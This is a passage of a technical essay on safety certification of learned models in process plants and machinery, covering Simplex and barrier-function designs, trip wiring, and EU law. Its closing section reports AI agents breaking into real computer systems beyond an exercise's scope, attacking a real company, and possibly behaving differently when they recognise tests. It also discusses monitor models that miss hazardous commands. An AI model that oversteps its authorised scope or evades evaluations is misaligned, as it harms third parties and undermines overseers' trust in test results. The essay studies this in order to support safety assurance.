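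In a plant, the recovery function can be very simple. ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists switching off the power as a possible backup, so a network that controls a compressor under a separate high-pressure trip already fits the pattern. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) states that in the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. A shutdown loop is similar, since the plant normally stays stopped until somebody restarts it.

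*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system whose backup controller doesn't have to be verified in advance. The system checks each recovery plan while the equipment is running and, if a new plan fails the check, follows the last one that passed, so even a neural network can be the backup. This flexibility matters less for a plant that can simply switch off its power.

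### Limiting the output

A designer can also leave the network in control but restrict its commands. Suppose a network sets a reactor's heating power. A conventional limiter reads the temperature and allows up to 40 kW below 150 °C, up to 10 kW between 150 and 170 °C, and none above 170 °C. If the network requests 60 kW at 140 °C, the heater receives 40 kW. The safety claim depends on the limiter, the thermometer and the power switch, not on what the network requests.

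ISO/IEC warns that such limits are not usually appropriate for systems that respond slowly to a command. The heating element and the reactor walls store heat, so the temperature may rise well past 170 °C after the limiter cuts the power. The limiter has to account for where the temperature is heading as well as its current value.

### Barrier functions for systems with inertia

A barrier function builds this look-ahead into the limit. Take a driverless truck in a warehouse that approaches a wall at speed v. It is a distance d from the wall, and its brakes can slow it by a = 2 metres per second every second. It needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Define

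h = 2ad − v²

The truck can stop in time as long as h is at least zero. At 4 metres per second it needs 4 metres to stop. If it is only 3 metres away, h is −4 and no command can prevent the collision.

A filter between the network and the motor keeps h from falling below zero. If the truck accelerates at u (negative when braking), h changes at a rate of −2v(a + u). One common rule lets h shrink more slowly the closer it is to zero, for example by no more than its own value per second. The highest acceleration that the filter allows is then

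u = h/2v − a

At 4 metres per second, this gives:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 32 | 2 m/s² | The truck may speed up |
| 8 m | 16 | 0 | It may hold its speed |
| 5 m | 4 | −1.5 m/s² | It must brake |
| 4 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | It must brake fully |

If the network's command is within the limit, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest allowed command. Hobbs and colleagues note that the filter intervenes more gradually than a Simplex switch, which can wear out actuators by jumping between two controllers.

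The guarantee holds only if the figures in it are correct. On a wet floor the brakes might slow the truck at only 1.2 m/s², and it would need 6.7 metres to stop instead of 4. A delay of half a second would add 2 metres. The distance to the wall also has to come from a sensor that the assessor accepts. F3269 allows a recovery function to use only data that the input manager has checked. If a second network used a camera image to estimate the distance, the truck would still hit a wall that this network failed to detect.

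### Adding a trip and vetoing one

In the three designs above, the network cannot influence the function that supervises it. Designers often want to connect a network more closely to the shutdown, and what they can claim then depends on the wiring. Suppose a complete conventional loop, including its valve, has a PFD of 0.0044, and a network misses 1 hazard in 100.

If either the conventional safety function or the network can stop the plant, the network can only add trips. The plant is unprotected only when both fail on the same demand, so the probability of failure on demand (PFD) cannot exceed the conventional function's 0.0044, even if the network misses every hazard. If the network's own PFD is 0.01 and the failures are fully independent, the combined PFD would be 0.0044 × 0.01, or 0.000044. Claiming a PFD below 0.0044 requires evidence about the network and about shared failures, but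 claiming 0.0044 does not.

If the plant stops only when both agree, the network can veto a trip. The shutdown then fails if either of them fails:

PFD = 0.0044 + 0.01 − 0.0044 × 0.01 ≈ 0.014

The loop has fallen from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Better hardware would not restore it, because the network's misses alone use up all that SIL 2 allows. To keep SIL 2, the wrongful vetoes would have to fit into the remaining 0.0056, and the developer would again need 530 demands without a failure, so a veto brings back the whole problem of certifying the model.

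| Wiring | Plant stops if | PFD | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional loop alone | The loop signals a hazard | 0.0044 | Those of the loop |
| Network can add a trip | Either signals a hazard | At most 0.0044 | Those of both |
| Network can veto a trip | Both signal a hazard | About 0.014 | Only those that coincide |

The last column shows why vetoes are tempting. A camera network that raises one false alarm in a million frames, at 25 frames a second, would stop the plant about every 11 hours if it could add trips. If it could veto trips instead, it would prevent most of the loop's own spurious trips. A compromise is to install an extra trip at 9 bar that the network can cancel, while giving it no control over the certified trip at 10 bar.

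A network also has a veto, though a less obvious one, if it smooths the transmitter's signal before the logic solver reads it, adjusts the setpoint, or can suspend the trip because it classifies the plant as starting up. If the network's false alarms lead operators to bypass the entire shutdown function 1% of the time, the PFD also rises to about 0.014. The network's trip therefore needs its own bypass.

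The terminology can also mislead. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) calls a pair of channels "2-of-2" when the system runs only while both agree, so either channel can stop it. IEC 61508 counts the channels needed for a trip and calls the same pair 1oo2, or "one out of two". An engineer who built the pair as 2oo2 in the IEC's sense would let either channel block a shutdown.

### Keeping the network and the trip apart

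Software engineers call the supervised arrangement a doer/checker pair. The doer performs the task, and the checker can stop it. This saves money because only the checker has to meet the higher SIL. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki cite expert estimates that moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 may double development costs.

SafeDSE is a design tool that chooses such patterns and assigns their programs to processor cores. A checker on the same core as the doer covers only systematic faults, so it must run on a different core to cover random hardware faults in the doer's core. IEC 61508 also requires all software on a shared core to meet the highest SIL present unless the developer shows that the parts are independent. A network running beside a SIL 2 trip without certified partitioning would therefore need development to SIL 2, which the pairing is meant to avoid.

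The tool also writes a safety argument for the finished design. Automated checks supported only 49% to 62% of the lowest-level claims in these arguments, and engineers have to support the rest by other means. The tool's fault model excludes application-software design faults that reappear in every implementation, such as the same misreading of a requirement.

Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the complex software must be unable to corrupt the simple component, the simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. In a plant, these conditions also apply to equipment outside the computers. The example loop with one transmitter, one logic solver and one valve had a PFD of about 0.018, of which the valve contributed 0.0131. If a perfect network with its own camera closes the same valve, the valve alone still gives a PFD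 of 0.0131, so the loop stays in SIL 1.

Sharing a sensor is more dangerous when the network also runs the process. Suppose the network controls the pressure using the same transmitter as the trip, and the transmitter sticks at 7 bar. The network lets the real pressure rise, and the trip does not act because it also reads 7 bar. The same fault creates the demand and disables the protection. If the transmitter failed this way once per million hours and every failure led to overpressure, an unchecked overpressure would occur about once in 114 years. With separate transmitters, a demand every ten years and a PFD of 0.0044, it would occur about once in 2,300 years. A control valve that doubles as the shutdown valve has the same weakness. Part 5 of IEC 61508 illustrates common cause failures between the control system and the safety system.

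The checker also has to stay simple enough to certify. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes laboratories in which AI plans the experiments and a "safety kernel" gives the final authorisation. The kernel compares each plan with the permitted operating conditions and runs it through a simulation of the laboratory. *GURU* (2026) places a rules engine between learned agents and validated algorithms. In both designs, conventional software makes the final decision, but certifying a simulator that predicts chemical reactions is a much larger task than certifying a program that compares one pressure with a limit.

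### When the network changes how often the trip has to act

A network outside the safety function can still affect safety by changing the number of demands on that function, so it falls under usage level C in TR 5469.

Suppose that a conventional controller lets the pressure reach the trip limit once in ten years. If the safety loop has a PFD of 0.0044, an overpressure goes unchecked about once in 2,300 years. A network that runs the plant closer to its limits might raise production but cause one demand a year, and an overpressure would then go unchecked about once in 230 years. The loop has not changed and its SIL 2 certificate is still valid, but it would need a PFD of 0.00044, which is SIL 3, to restore the original risk. A network that kept the pressure steadier could instead reduce the risk.

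If the network causes more than one demand a year on the safety loop, the loop moves to the PFH scale, which measures the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A loop with one dangerous failure per million hours is at the upper limit of the SIL 2 band on that scale.

The demand rate in the plant's risk analysis therefore depends on how the network behaves, but it is much easier to check than a miss rate because the operator can count the trips. According to the IEC, the demand rate covers only events in which harm would occur without the safety function, so it may be lower than the rate at which the function triggers. Counting every trip therefore gives a cautious estimate. The operator would have to repeat the count after retraining.

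Counting is not enough if the conventional trip cannot catch the network's errors. Lundteigen explains that when safety depends on a control function operating continuously, that function falls within the scope of functional safety. The network would then need its own SIL. TR 5469 also makes no exception to its conclusion about class III technology at usage level C, so a network that nobody knows how to assure is formally a problem even with a good trip in place.

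### Hazards that a conventional function cannot handle

#### Only the network can perceive the hazard

A pressure trip can detect high pressure without a learned model, but no simple device can tell a person from a vehicle. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design in which a conventional checker monitors a car's learned perception, using a laser scanner and a classical algorithm. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the equipment.

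If k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres, for example, a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, is certain to be detected only within 10 metres. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in that distance from about 39 km/h, ignoring delays, and the guarantee does not hold at higher speeds. The checker also can detect an obstacle but not identify it, and its only response is a full stop.

Bansal and colleagues let the checker use some of the network's output to avoid needless stops, although safety standards normally prohibit this. In their example, the checker uses the learned lane detection, which neither depends on the learned obstacle detection nor feeds into it. They derive conditions under which the original guarantees still hold. An assessor would have to examine what happens when the detected lane is wrong. If the checker then ignores an obstacle in the car's path, the lane detector can prevent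 a necessary stop.

No such partial solution exists for the flame camera, because a heat switch would respond too late. The network is therefore the safety function, and its developer needs the evidence described in earlier sections.

#### The safe state is too far away

A trip can detect the hazard and still act too late. Suppose the pressure trip acts at 10 bar, the vessel can withstand 14 bar, and the loop takes 11 seconds from the first high reading to a closed valve. If the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a second, it peaks at 11.1 bar. If a network opens the feed so abruptly that the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a second, it reaches 15.5 bar before the valve has closed. The loop meets its specification, but the specification was based on slower pressure changes than the network can cause.

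The designer could either limit how fast the network can open the feed, so that the pressure never rises faster than 0.36 bar a second, or lower the trip limit to 8.5 bar.

#### The limits leave the network nothing to do

Lowering the trip limit may remove the reason for installing the network. If a conventional controller already runs the plant at 8 bar and the network was meant to run it at 9 bar, a limit of 8.5 bar prevents that. ISO/IEC warns that overly simple output limits can make an AI component mimic the limiter, which cancels the benefit of using AI.

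The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. To find out when an intervention becomes acceptable, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they chose a margin of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a pull-up could still avoid the ground, and counted a recovery as nuisance-free only if it began later than that. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

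## European law and the certificates issued so far

If no conventional function can detect a hazard, the learned model is itself the safety function, and whether it is safe enough to sell in Europe is partly a legal question. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machines and the safety components sold for them, including software, so it applies to the person detector in the robot cell.

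### Who assesses a learned safety component

For most machines, manufacturers may declare for themselves that the product meets the law. Annex I of the Regulation lists riskier products in two parts. Products in Part A always need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do this work. Products in Part B also need it unless the manufacturer fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has officially listed as a way of complying with a law.

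Part A has two entries on machine learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, such as a person detector that a camera maker sells separately. The other covers machines with such a system built in, such as a robot whose maker trained its own detector. For these machines, the notified body assesses only the built-in system.

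The manufacturer can choose between three procedures, as Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, explains for the German engineering association VDMA:

- The notified body examines a sample of the design, and the manufacturer ensures that every unit matches it.
- The notified body approves the manufacturer's full quality assurance system.
- The notified body examines each unit individually.

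A product category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology. Both of these further conditions apply to the learned models described so far.

The notified body checks the product against the safety requirements in Annex III. These set no SIL or maximum failure rate for control systems. Several of them are nevertheless difficult for a learned model:

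- Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if this could be hazardous, even during a learning phase.
- If the system is self-evolving and works with varying levels of autonomy, it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.
- Such a system must also be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

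If the Chalmers access gate counted as self-evolving, it would have difficulty meeting the last of these, because its log kept only the attempts that the network classified as "authorized" and left out the refusals, which were also safety decisions.

Taken literally, the requirement on errors rules out any network with a known miss rate. However, under Annex III, if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the design must come as close to it as possible. A developer could argue that a small remaining miss rate is the best anyone can achieve. This argument is stronger for a network that tells people from vehicles than for one that detects high pressure, because a conventional trip already does that well.

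### Two readings of "self-evolving"

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only models that keep learning in service, or it could also cover models with fixed parameters, because they too learned their behaviour through training. The vast majority of deployed AI systems have fixed parameters (Intertek, 2025), so the narrower reading would exclude them.

The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrow reading, since a frozen network does not evolve. Annex III also supports this reading. It requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that could arise later from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, which suggests change after the sale.

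Intertek, a testing and certification company, supports the broad reading. Its paper *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* bases the test on what a system can do rather than when it learned to do it. A model with fixed parameters may therefore qualify as self-evolving if it learned during training to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells AI assessments and would gain customers from this reading, but the reading also has some support in the law.

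Recital 55, part of the Regulation's explanatory introduction, exempts software from third-party assessment if it can neither learn nor develop further and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen flame network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its rule for recognising a flame. Gorenflos López places conventional software and continuously learning software at opposite ends of a scale with many gradations, and a frozen network falls between the two.

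The ban on hazardous changes during a learning phase also supports the broad reading of "self-evolving". A person detector that changed its own decision rule in service would struggle to comply with the ban. If the term covered only systems that do this, the two entries in Part A would mostly cover products that the Regulation hardly allows.

The wording therefore favours the narrow reading, but the purpose of Part A favours the broad one. There is no official interpretation yet, and the obvious place for one is the Commission's guide to the Regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* tracks the guide's progress. On 5 November 2026 the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters, on subjects such as cybersecurity and seat belts. The group writing the guide had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. Even a finished chapter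 would not bind a court, since the Commission has confirmed that the guide is purely supportive.

According to IBF Solutions, four industry associations representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and lifting equipment have asked for the two entries to be postponed. The 2026 amendments to the Regulation did not postpone the entries or define the term.

The practical effect of the dispute depends on the product:

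| Learned model | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector that keeps learning in service | Always needs a notified body | Always needs a notified body |
| Frozen person detector | Needs a notified body unless harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements | Always needs a notified body |
| Frozen network, sold as software, that shuts down an overheating machine | The manufacturer may assess it alone | Always needs a notified body |

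Devices that detect people are in Part B whatever technology they use. Harmonised machinery standards for AI are not yet available, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes, so the maker of a frozen person detector will probably need a notified body for now on either reading. The dispute matters more for the overheating network, which detects no people. The table assumes that this network is not a "logic unit to ensure safety functions", another category in Part B.

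### What Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed

A learned safety component in a machine was also due to come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. To avoid the overlap, legislators amended both laws through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which came into force on 27 July 2026. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, the change for machinery came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

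Annex I of the AI Act divides existing product laws into two sections. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, but legislators have to build those requirements into the sector's own rules for products under Section B. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

The Commission must now add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, record keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also cover quality management and what the manufacturer does after the sale, such as monitoring the product.

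Human oversight will have to be defined carefully for shutdown functions, because in many uses of AI it means that a person can overrule the system. A person who can cancel a trip has the same effect on the PFD as a network that can cancel one, and the Machinery Regulation already forbids preventing a machine from stopping after a stop command. People overseeing a learned trip should therefore be able to order extra stops and review past decisions, but not block a stop in progress.

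The Machinery Regulation starts to apply about 18 months before the deadline for the new AI requirements. In between, notified bodies have to assess learned components against the general requirements on control systems. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act. Until machinery has its own standards, the law presumes that an AI system that complies with the AI Act's standards also meets the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. But the AI Act's standards are also late, and their delay was one reason its high-risk rules were postponed.

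The delegated acts may also omit an acceptable failure rate, which Levy and Perl found missing from the AI Act. If the Commission copies the accuracy requirement without adding a number, the number will still have to come from the risk analysis and the SIL.

### Overheating as a test case

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on the term "safety component", which the same amendment clarified. Under the European Union's new definition, a component qualifies in either of two ways:

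- It fulfils a safety function, which means that its provider intends it to avert or reduce dangers to people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety, or property.

AI used only for user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or similar non-safety purposes does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, illustrates the difference with two industrial systems, one that optimises energy consumption and one that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown. The overheating detector clearly qualifies by its purpose, so there is no need to assess what would happen if it failed. The energy optimiser does not qualify if an error only reduces efficiency.

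The cases in between are harder. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) predates the new definition but interprets a safety function in the same way. Some of its examples, added to DLA Piper's, give this picture:

| AI function | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects dangerous overheating and shuts the machine down | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent harm |
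| Detects wear in parts whose failure could injure someone | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent harm, even though it stops nothing |
| Saves fuel in a gas appliance, where an error could cause carbon monoxide to form | Yes | Its failure endangers people |
| Schedules heating to save energy | No | An error causes only discomfort or higher bills |

The wear detector corresponds to usage level A2 in TR 5469 if it monitors parts of the safety system. So European law, like TR 5469, does not exempt a network just because it only diagnoses faults. The fuel-saving network corresponds to level C because it runs the process and can create the hazard.

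Suppose the energy optimiser could overheat the machine, but a certified thermal cut-out would stop the machine in time. The manufacturer could argue that the optimiser is not a safety component, because the draft guidelines require a real danger in the context of the product, not just a theoretical one. Conventional supervision would then have a legal advantage as well as a technical one. The argument would fail if the optimiser could also disable the cut-out or heat the machine faster than the cut-out can respond.

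For an AI safety component to be high-risk, the product law must also require third-party assessment. Under the Commission's draft, a product meets this condition even if its manufacturer can avoid the notified body by applying harmonised standards. A person detector with frozen weights would therefore be high-risk on either reading of "self-evolving", and the new machinery requirements would apply to it from 2028.

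The frozen overheating detector is again the exception. It is clearly a safety component under the amended definition, but whether it is high-risk depends on how one word in the Machinery Regulation is read. On the narrow reading, the regulation does not require a third party to assess the detector, so it is not high-risk. On the broad reading, a notified body must assess it, so it is high-risk and has to meet the AI requirements.

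The two laws also define "safety component" differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, it is a component that is sold separately and that the machine can function without. A detector built in by the machine's manufacturer does not meet this definition, so Part A has a separate entry for embedded systems. Under the Commission's draft, only the AI Act's definition counts when deciding whether a system is high-risk.

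### Process plants, nuclear sites and railways

Much of a process plant is outside the Machinery Regulation because a vessel and its pipes have no drive system or moving parts. Other product laws cover pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, and the Commission's draft gives an example of a learned shutdown function for each. The pressure equipment example is an AI system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown, and the explosive atmospheres example is one that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown.

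The amendment moved only machinery out of Section A. If the product law requires third-party assessment, the AI Act's requirements will therefore apply directly to these two systems from 2 August 2028. The Commission can still limit requirements that duplicate the sector's own law, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. Two networks with the same architecture could therefore fall under different rules if one stops a robot and the other closes a valve on a pressure vessel.

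The AI Act separately lists safety components in the management and operation of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, and its requirements for these begin earlier, on 2 December 2027. A learned trip at a gas supply facility could come under this heading even if the same trip at a chemical plant did not.

Under a transitional rule in the AI Act, a manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the requirements begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. This could reduce safety by discouraging a supplier of a learned pressure trip from retraining its network after August 2028, even to correct a known weakness, because the correction might count as a significant change.

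The Machinery Regulation does not apply to machinery specially designed for or used in a nuclear installation if complying could undermine nuclear safety. The national nuclear regulator decides whether to approve a reactor trip system, and it would give little weight to a certificate for a warehouse sensor. The required PFD can also be much lower, as with the target of 0.001 at Sizewell B.

Trains are also outside the Machinery Regulation, apart from machinery mounted on them. The Commission's draft treats an AI system that monitors a train's speed limits to prevent collisions as a safety component. But railway law is in Section B of the AI Act, so the requirements will apply to such a system only through railway rules. The railway software standard's drafters doubt that current techniques are good enough.

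No certificate for a learned model that commands the shutdown is publicly known in any of these three sectors. The Commission's examples of pressure and train systems illustrate legal categories and do not describe products on sale. A certificate could still exist, since operators and regulators keep many safety cases confidential, but anyone proposing such a model should not expect to find a precedent.

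### What the product certificates cover

Safety sensors for machines are the most likely place to find a precedent for certifying a learned model. In 2025 Invanta announced a camera sensor with a SIL 1 rating. This sensor would be an important precedent if an independent assessor had accepted a learned model as part of its safety function, but the rating alone does not show that this happened.

A certificate can cover a camera's hardware, its processor and the software libraries that run a network without covering the network's ability to recognise people. What matters is how the certificate defines the safety function:

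| Certified function | Does a missed person count as a dangerous failure? |
|---|---|
| Deliver an undamaged image or report a fault | No |
| Run the network's calculations correctly or report a fault | No |
| Signal a stop whenever a person is within 3 metres | Yes |

All three could appear in a brochure as a "SIL 1 AI camera". To tell them apart, a buyer needs the name of the assessor, the standard and edition, the exact wording of the function and the conditions of use in the safety manual. Without these details, Invanta's announcement does not establish that anyone has certified a learned trip.

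The first certified learned shutdown function could plausibly be at SIL 1, because Braband and Schäbe expect statistical testing to be sufficient at that level. But a person detector in a busy robot cell faces many demands a day, so its developer would need 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, whereas 30 demands without one are enough for a low-demand function.

Sonair and SICK offer certified sensors that monitor a three-dimensional space. Sonair's uses ultrasound, and SICK's is a camera that measures how long light takes to return from an object. Either sensor can protect people by measuring a distance and comparing it with the edge of a protected zone, which is the same kind of rule as the pressure trip. This task needs no learned model, so a certificate for it does not show that an assessor has accepted a learned model. The drawback is that such a sensor stops the robot for a vehicle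 as readily as for a person.

SICK sells its AI product as an assistance function instead, which fits the approach of keeping a conventional safety function in charge. The word "assistance" does not settle the product's legal status, because under the Commission's draft the intended purpose also depends on the instructions, the technical documentation and the sales material. If these present an assistance system as a way to prevent people from being hit, it may count as a safety component. The draft also classes lane assistance in cars as a safety component, because a steering error could cause a collision even if the provider only meant to make driving more pleasant.

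### Different certificates for different claims

A notified body examines a product's design and certifies that it meets the legal requirements, which do not specify a SIL. A functional safety certificate, from a TÜV company or exida for example, covers a component's capability under a standard such as IEC 61508. A manufacturer can use either certificate as evidence towards the other, but neither replaces the assessment of the installed loop.

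Certificates issued under the 2006 directive remain valid until they expire, but the European Commission says products may need a supplementary certificate if new requirements on AI or cybersecurity apply to them. The notified body then assesses only the new requirements. A manufacturer that adds a learned detector to an already certified machine therefore cannot rely on the old certificate for the detector.

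The TÜV organisations launched a general AI certification in November 2026. It may help a buyer judge how carefully a company develops and manages its AI, but to use a flame network in a SIL 2 loop, the designer needs a defined safety function, stated operating conditions and a probability of missing a fire. A certificate without these gives the designer no value to add to the 0.0044 for the transmitter, even if the organisation that issued it also certifies safety controllers.

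## What these practices imply for verifying AI agents

The models considered so far each perform one fixed task, such as detecting fire in an image. An AI agent uses a general-purpose model to plan its own sequence of actions, which it carries out through software tools or equipment. Suppose a company lets an agent operate the gas plant's control software. The agent reads measurements and maintenance records, changes setpoints, opens and closes valves, and schedules repairs. If an operator asks it to raise production by 5%, the agent chooses the steps.

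### Hazard, demand and safe state

Engineers can begin the analysis as they would for the pressure trip.

| | Pressure trip | Check on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Overpressure in the vessel | Overpressure that the agent's commands cause |
| Demand | A blockage downstream | The agent proposes a hazardous command, such as closing the outlet while gas is flowing in |
| Safety function | Close the shutdown valve above the limit | Block the command before it reaches the plant |
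| Safe state | Valve closed, flow stopped | Depends on what the agent has already done |

The safe state is the hardest to define. Suppose the agent is switching the gas flow from one filter to another. It closes the first filter's outlet, and a monitor then blocks the command to open the second filter's outlet. Gas keeps arriving with no way out, so blocking the command has created a hazard. The monitor would have to check the whole procedure before the first step, or command a known safe state, such as a closed inlet valve.

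### What each earlier argument would need

| Argument | Evidence for the flame camera | Position with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Development evidence | Specified and traceable training data | Another company trained the model, mostly on data that have nothing to do with the plant |
| Measured failure rate | Hundreds of representative fires | Nobody knows how often each kind of task will occur |
| Exhaustive checking | Not possible for images | Not possible for text of any length |
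| Performance limitations | A list of triggering conditions, such as steam | The list has to include conflicting instructions and tasks with no permitted solution |
| Diverse channels | A second detector that misses different fires | A monitor built on a similar model may misjudge the same commands |
| Conventional supervision | Not possible, because a heat switch responds too late | Possible wherever a simple function can detect the hazard in time |

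Of these practices, only supervising with a conventional safety system is easier for the agent than for the camera, because a pressure trip detects overpressure whatever caused it. The agent itself would probably belong in class III of TR 5469, for which no adequate methods are known.

#### No complete specification

An agent's instructions might amount to "run the plant efficiently and keep it safe". Engineers can forbid individual commands, but a sequence of permitted ones can still be hazardous. Opening the inlet and closing the outlet are each routine, but doing both overfills the vessel. With 50 possible commands, there are about 10³⁴ different 20-step procedures, far too many to check.

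*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as grounds for confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope". Somebody has to define that scope for an agent, and recent incidents suggest that written instructions are not enough to enforce it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during exercises to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They were not told which systems were in scope.

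During an exercise, one model, Claude Opus 4.7, found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In its written reasoning, the model identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it, and then attacked it. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

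Clearer instructions make a violation less likely but do not rule one out. An agent in the plant could treat every valve it can reach as part of its job, so the operator should also limit its scope through access rights. If the agent's account cannot write to the pressure trip, the safety claim does not depend on how the agent interprets its task.

#### An open-ended operational profile

To measure how often an agent proposes something hazardous, a tester needs tasks in the same proportions as in real use. Existing tests do not provide this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of a UK AI Security Institute test. The testers had switched off the safeguards against misuse and deliberately enabled internet access, so this figure does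 not measure the rate in real use.

Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%. The program that ran the exercise was designed to provoke such behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use.

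For a plant, that unknown frequency can matter more than the measured rate. Suppose the agent acts harmfully in 31% of tasks that have no permitted solution. If 1 task in 10,000 has no permitted solution, the agent acts harmfully in about 1 task in 32,000. If 1 in 100 has none, it does so in about 1 in 320. An operator could make such tasks rarer by giving the agent an acceptable way to stop, such as reporting that a 5% production increase would exceed the pressure limit.

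#### Frequent updates

Like the thousand cameras described earlier, a fleet of 1,000 agents would need to run for about four months without a harmful action to show that an agent's rate of such actions is within the SIL 2 limit. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, no version runs long enough to show this. Changes to the agent's instructions, tools or stored notes can also alter its behaviour, so each change should count as a new version too.

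A newer model can be less safe than an older one in some situations. Anthropic replayed moments from the incidents just before a model acted harmfully and recorded whether other models would take the harmful action. Claude Opus 5 avoided it every time at the moment from Claude Mythos 5's run. At a moment from an internal research model's run, Claude Opus 5 almost never avoided it, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 did about 85% of the time. An operator who relied on the average improvement could miss that the newer model is worse in the one situation that matters to the plant.

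Outside review also takes time. In May, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. That part argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or less capable models automating research was low. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already covered Claude Mythos 5 and other newer models.

#### Behaviour that may differ under test

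A pressure transmitter responds to a technician's pump just as it would to gas from the process, but an agent may behave differently if something in its input suggests a test. The usual concern is that it behaves better in tests, so a clean record makes it look safer than it is. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report and acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

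The September assessment describes the opposite problem. The models harmed real systems while often describing them in their reasoning as simulated or part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It then reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in its transcript, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

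Closing the internet connection fixes an operational failure but not biased reasoning, which is a systematic fault that can recur wherever the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated a fault this severe. They had never included an exercise that showed mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope.

An assessor who suspects that the agent recognises tests faces the same problem as one who suspects that tests are correlated. In the earlier example, a 5% doubt of this kind kept confidence below 95%, however many tests the system passed. Replaying real situations from the plant and recording only the agent's next command would reduce the doubt, because the input would be genuine. But this method tests one command at a time, and the hazard may come from a sequence of commands.

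### A monitor that misses 5%

Suppose the agent proposes a hazardous command once per 1,000 hours of operation. A second model, the monitor, reads each command before it reaches the plant and misses 5% of the hazardous ones. The rate of harmful actions is

1/1,000 × 0.05 = 0.00005 per hour

or one per 20,000 hours. For a single agent that is once in 2.3 years. Across 1,000 agents it is once every 20 hours, or 438 times a year.

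The rate for one agent is five times the upper limit of the SIL 1 band. To meet that limit, the monitor could miss at most 1% of hazardous commands, and for SIL 2 at most 0.1%. Limiting the whole fleet to one harmful action a year would require a miss rate of about 1 in 8,760. By the 3/p rule, showing this would take a test of about 26,000 hazardous commands with no misses.

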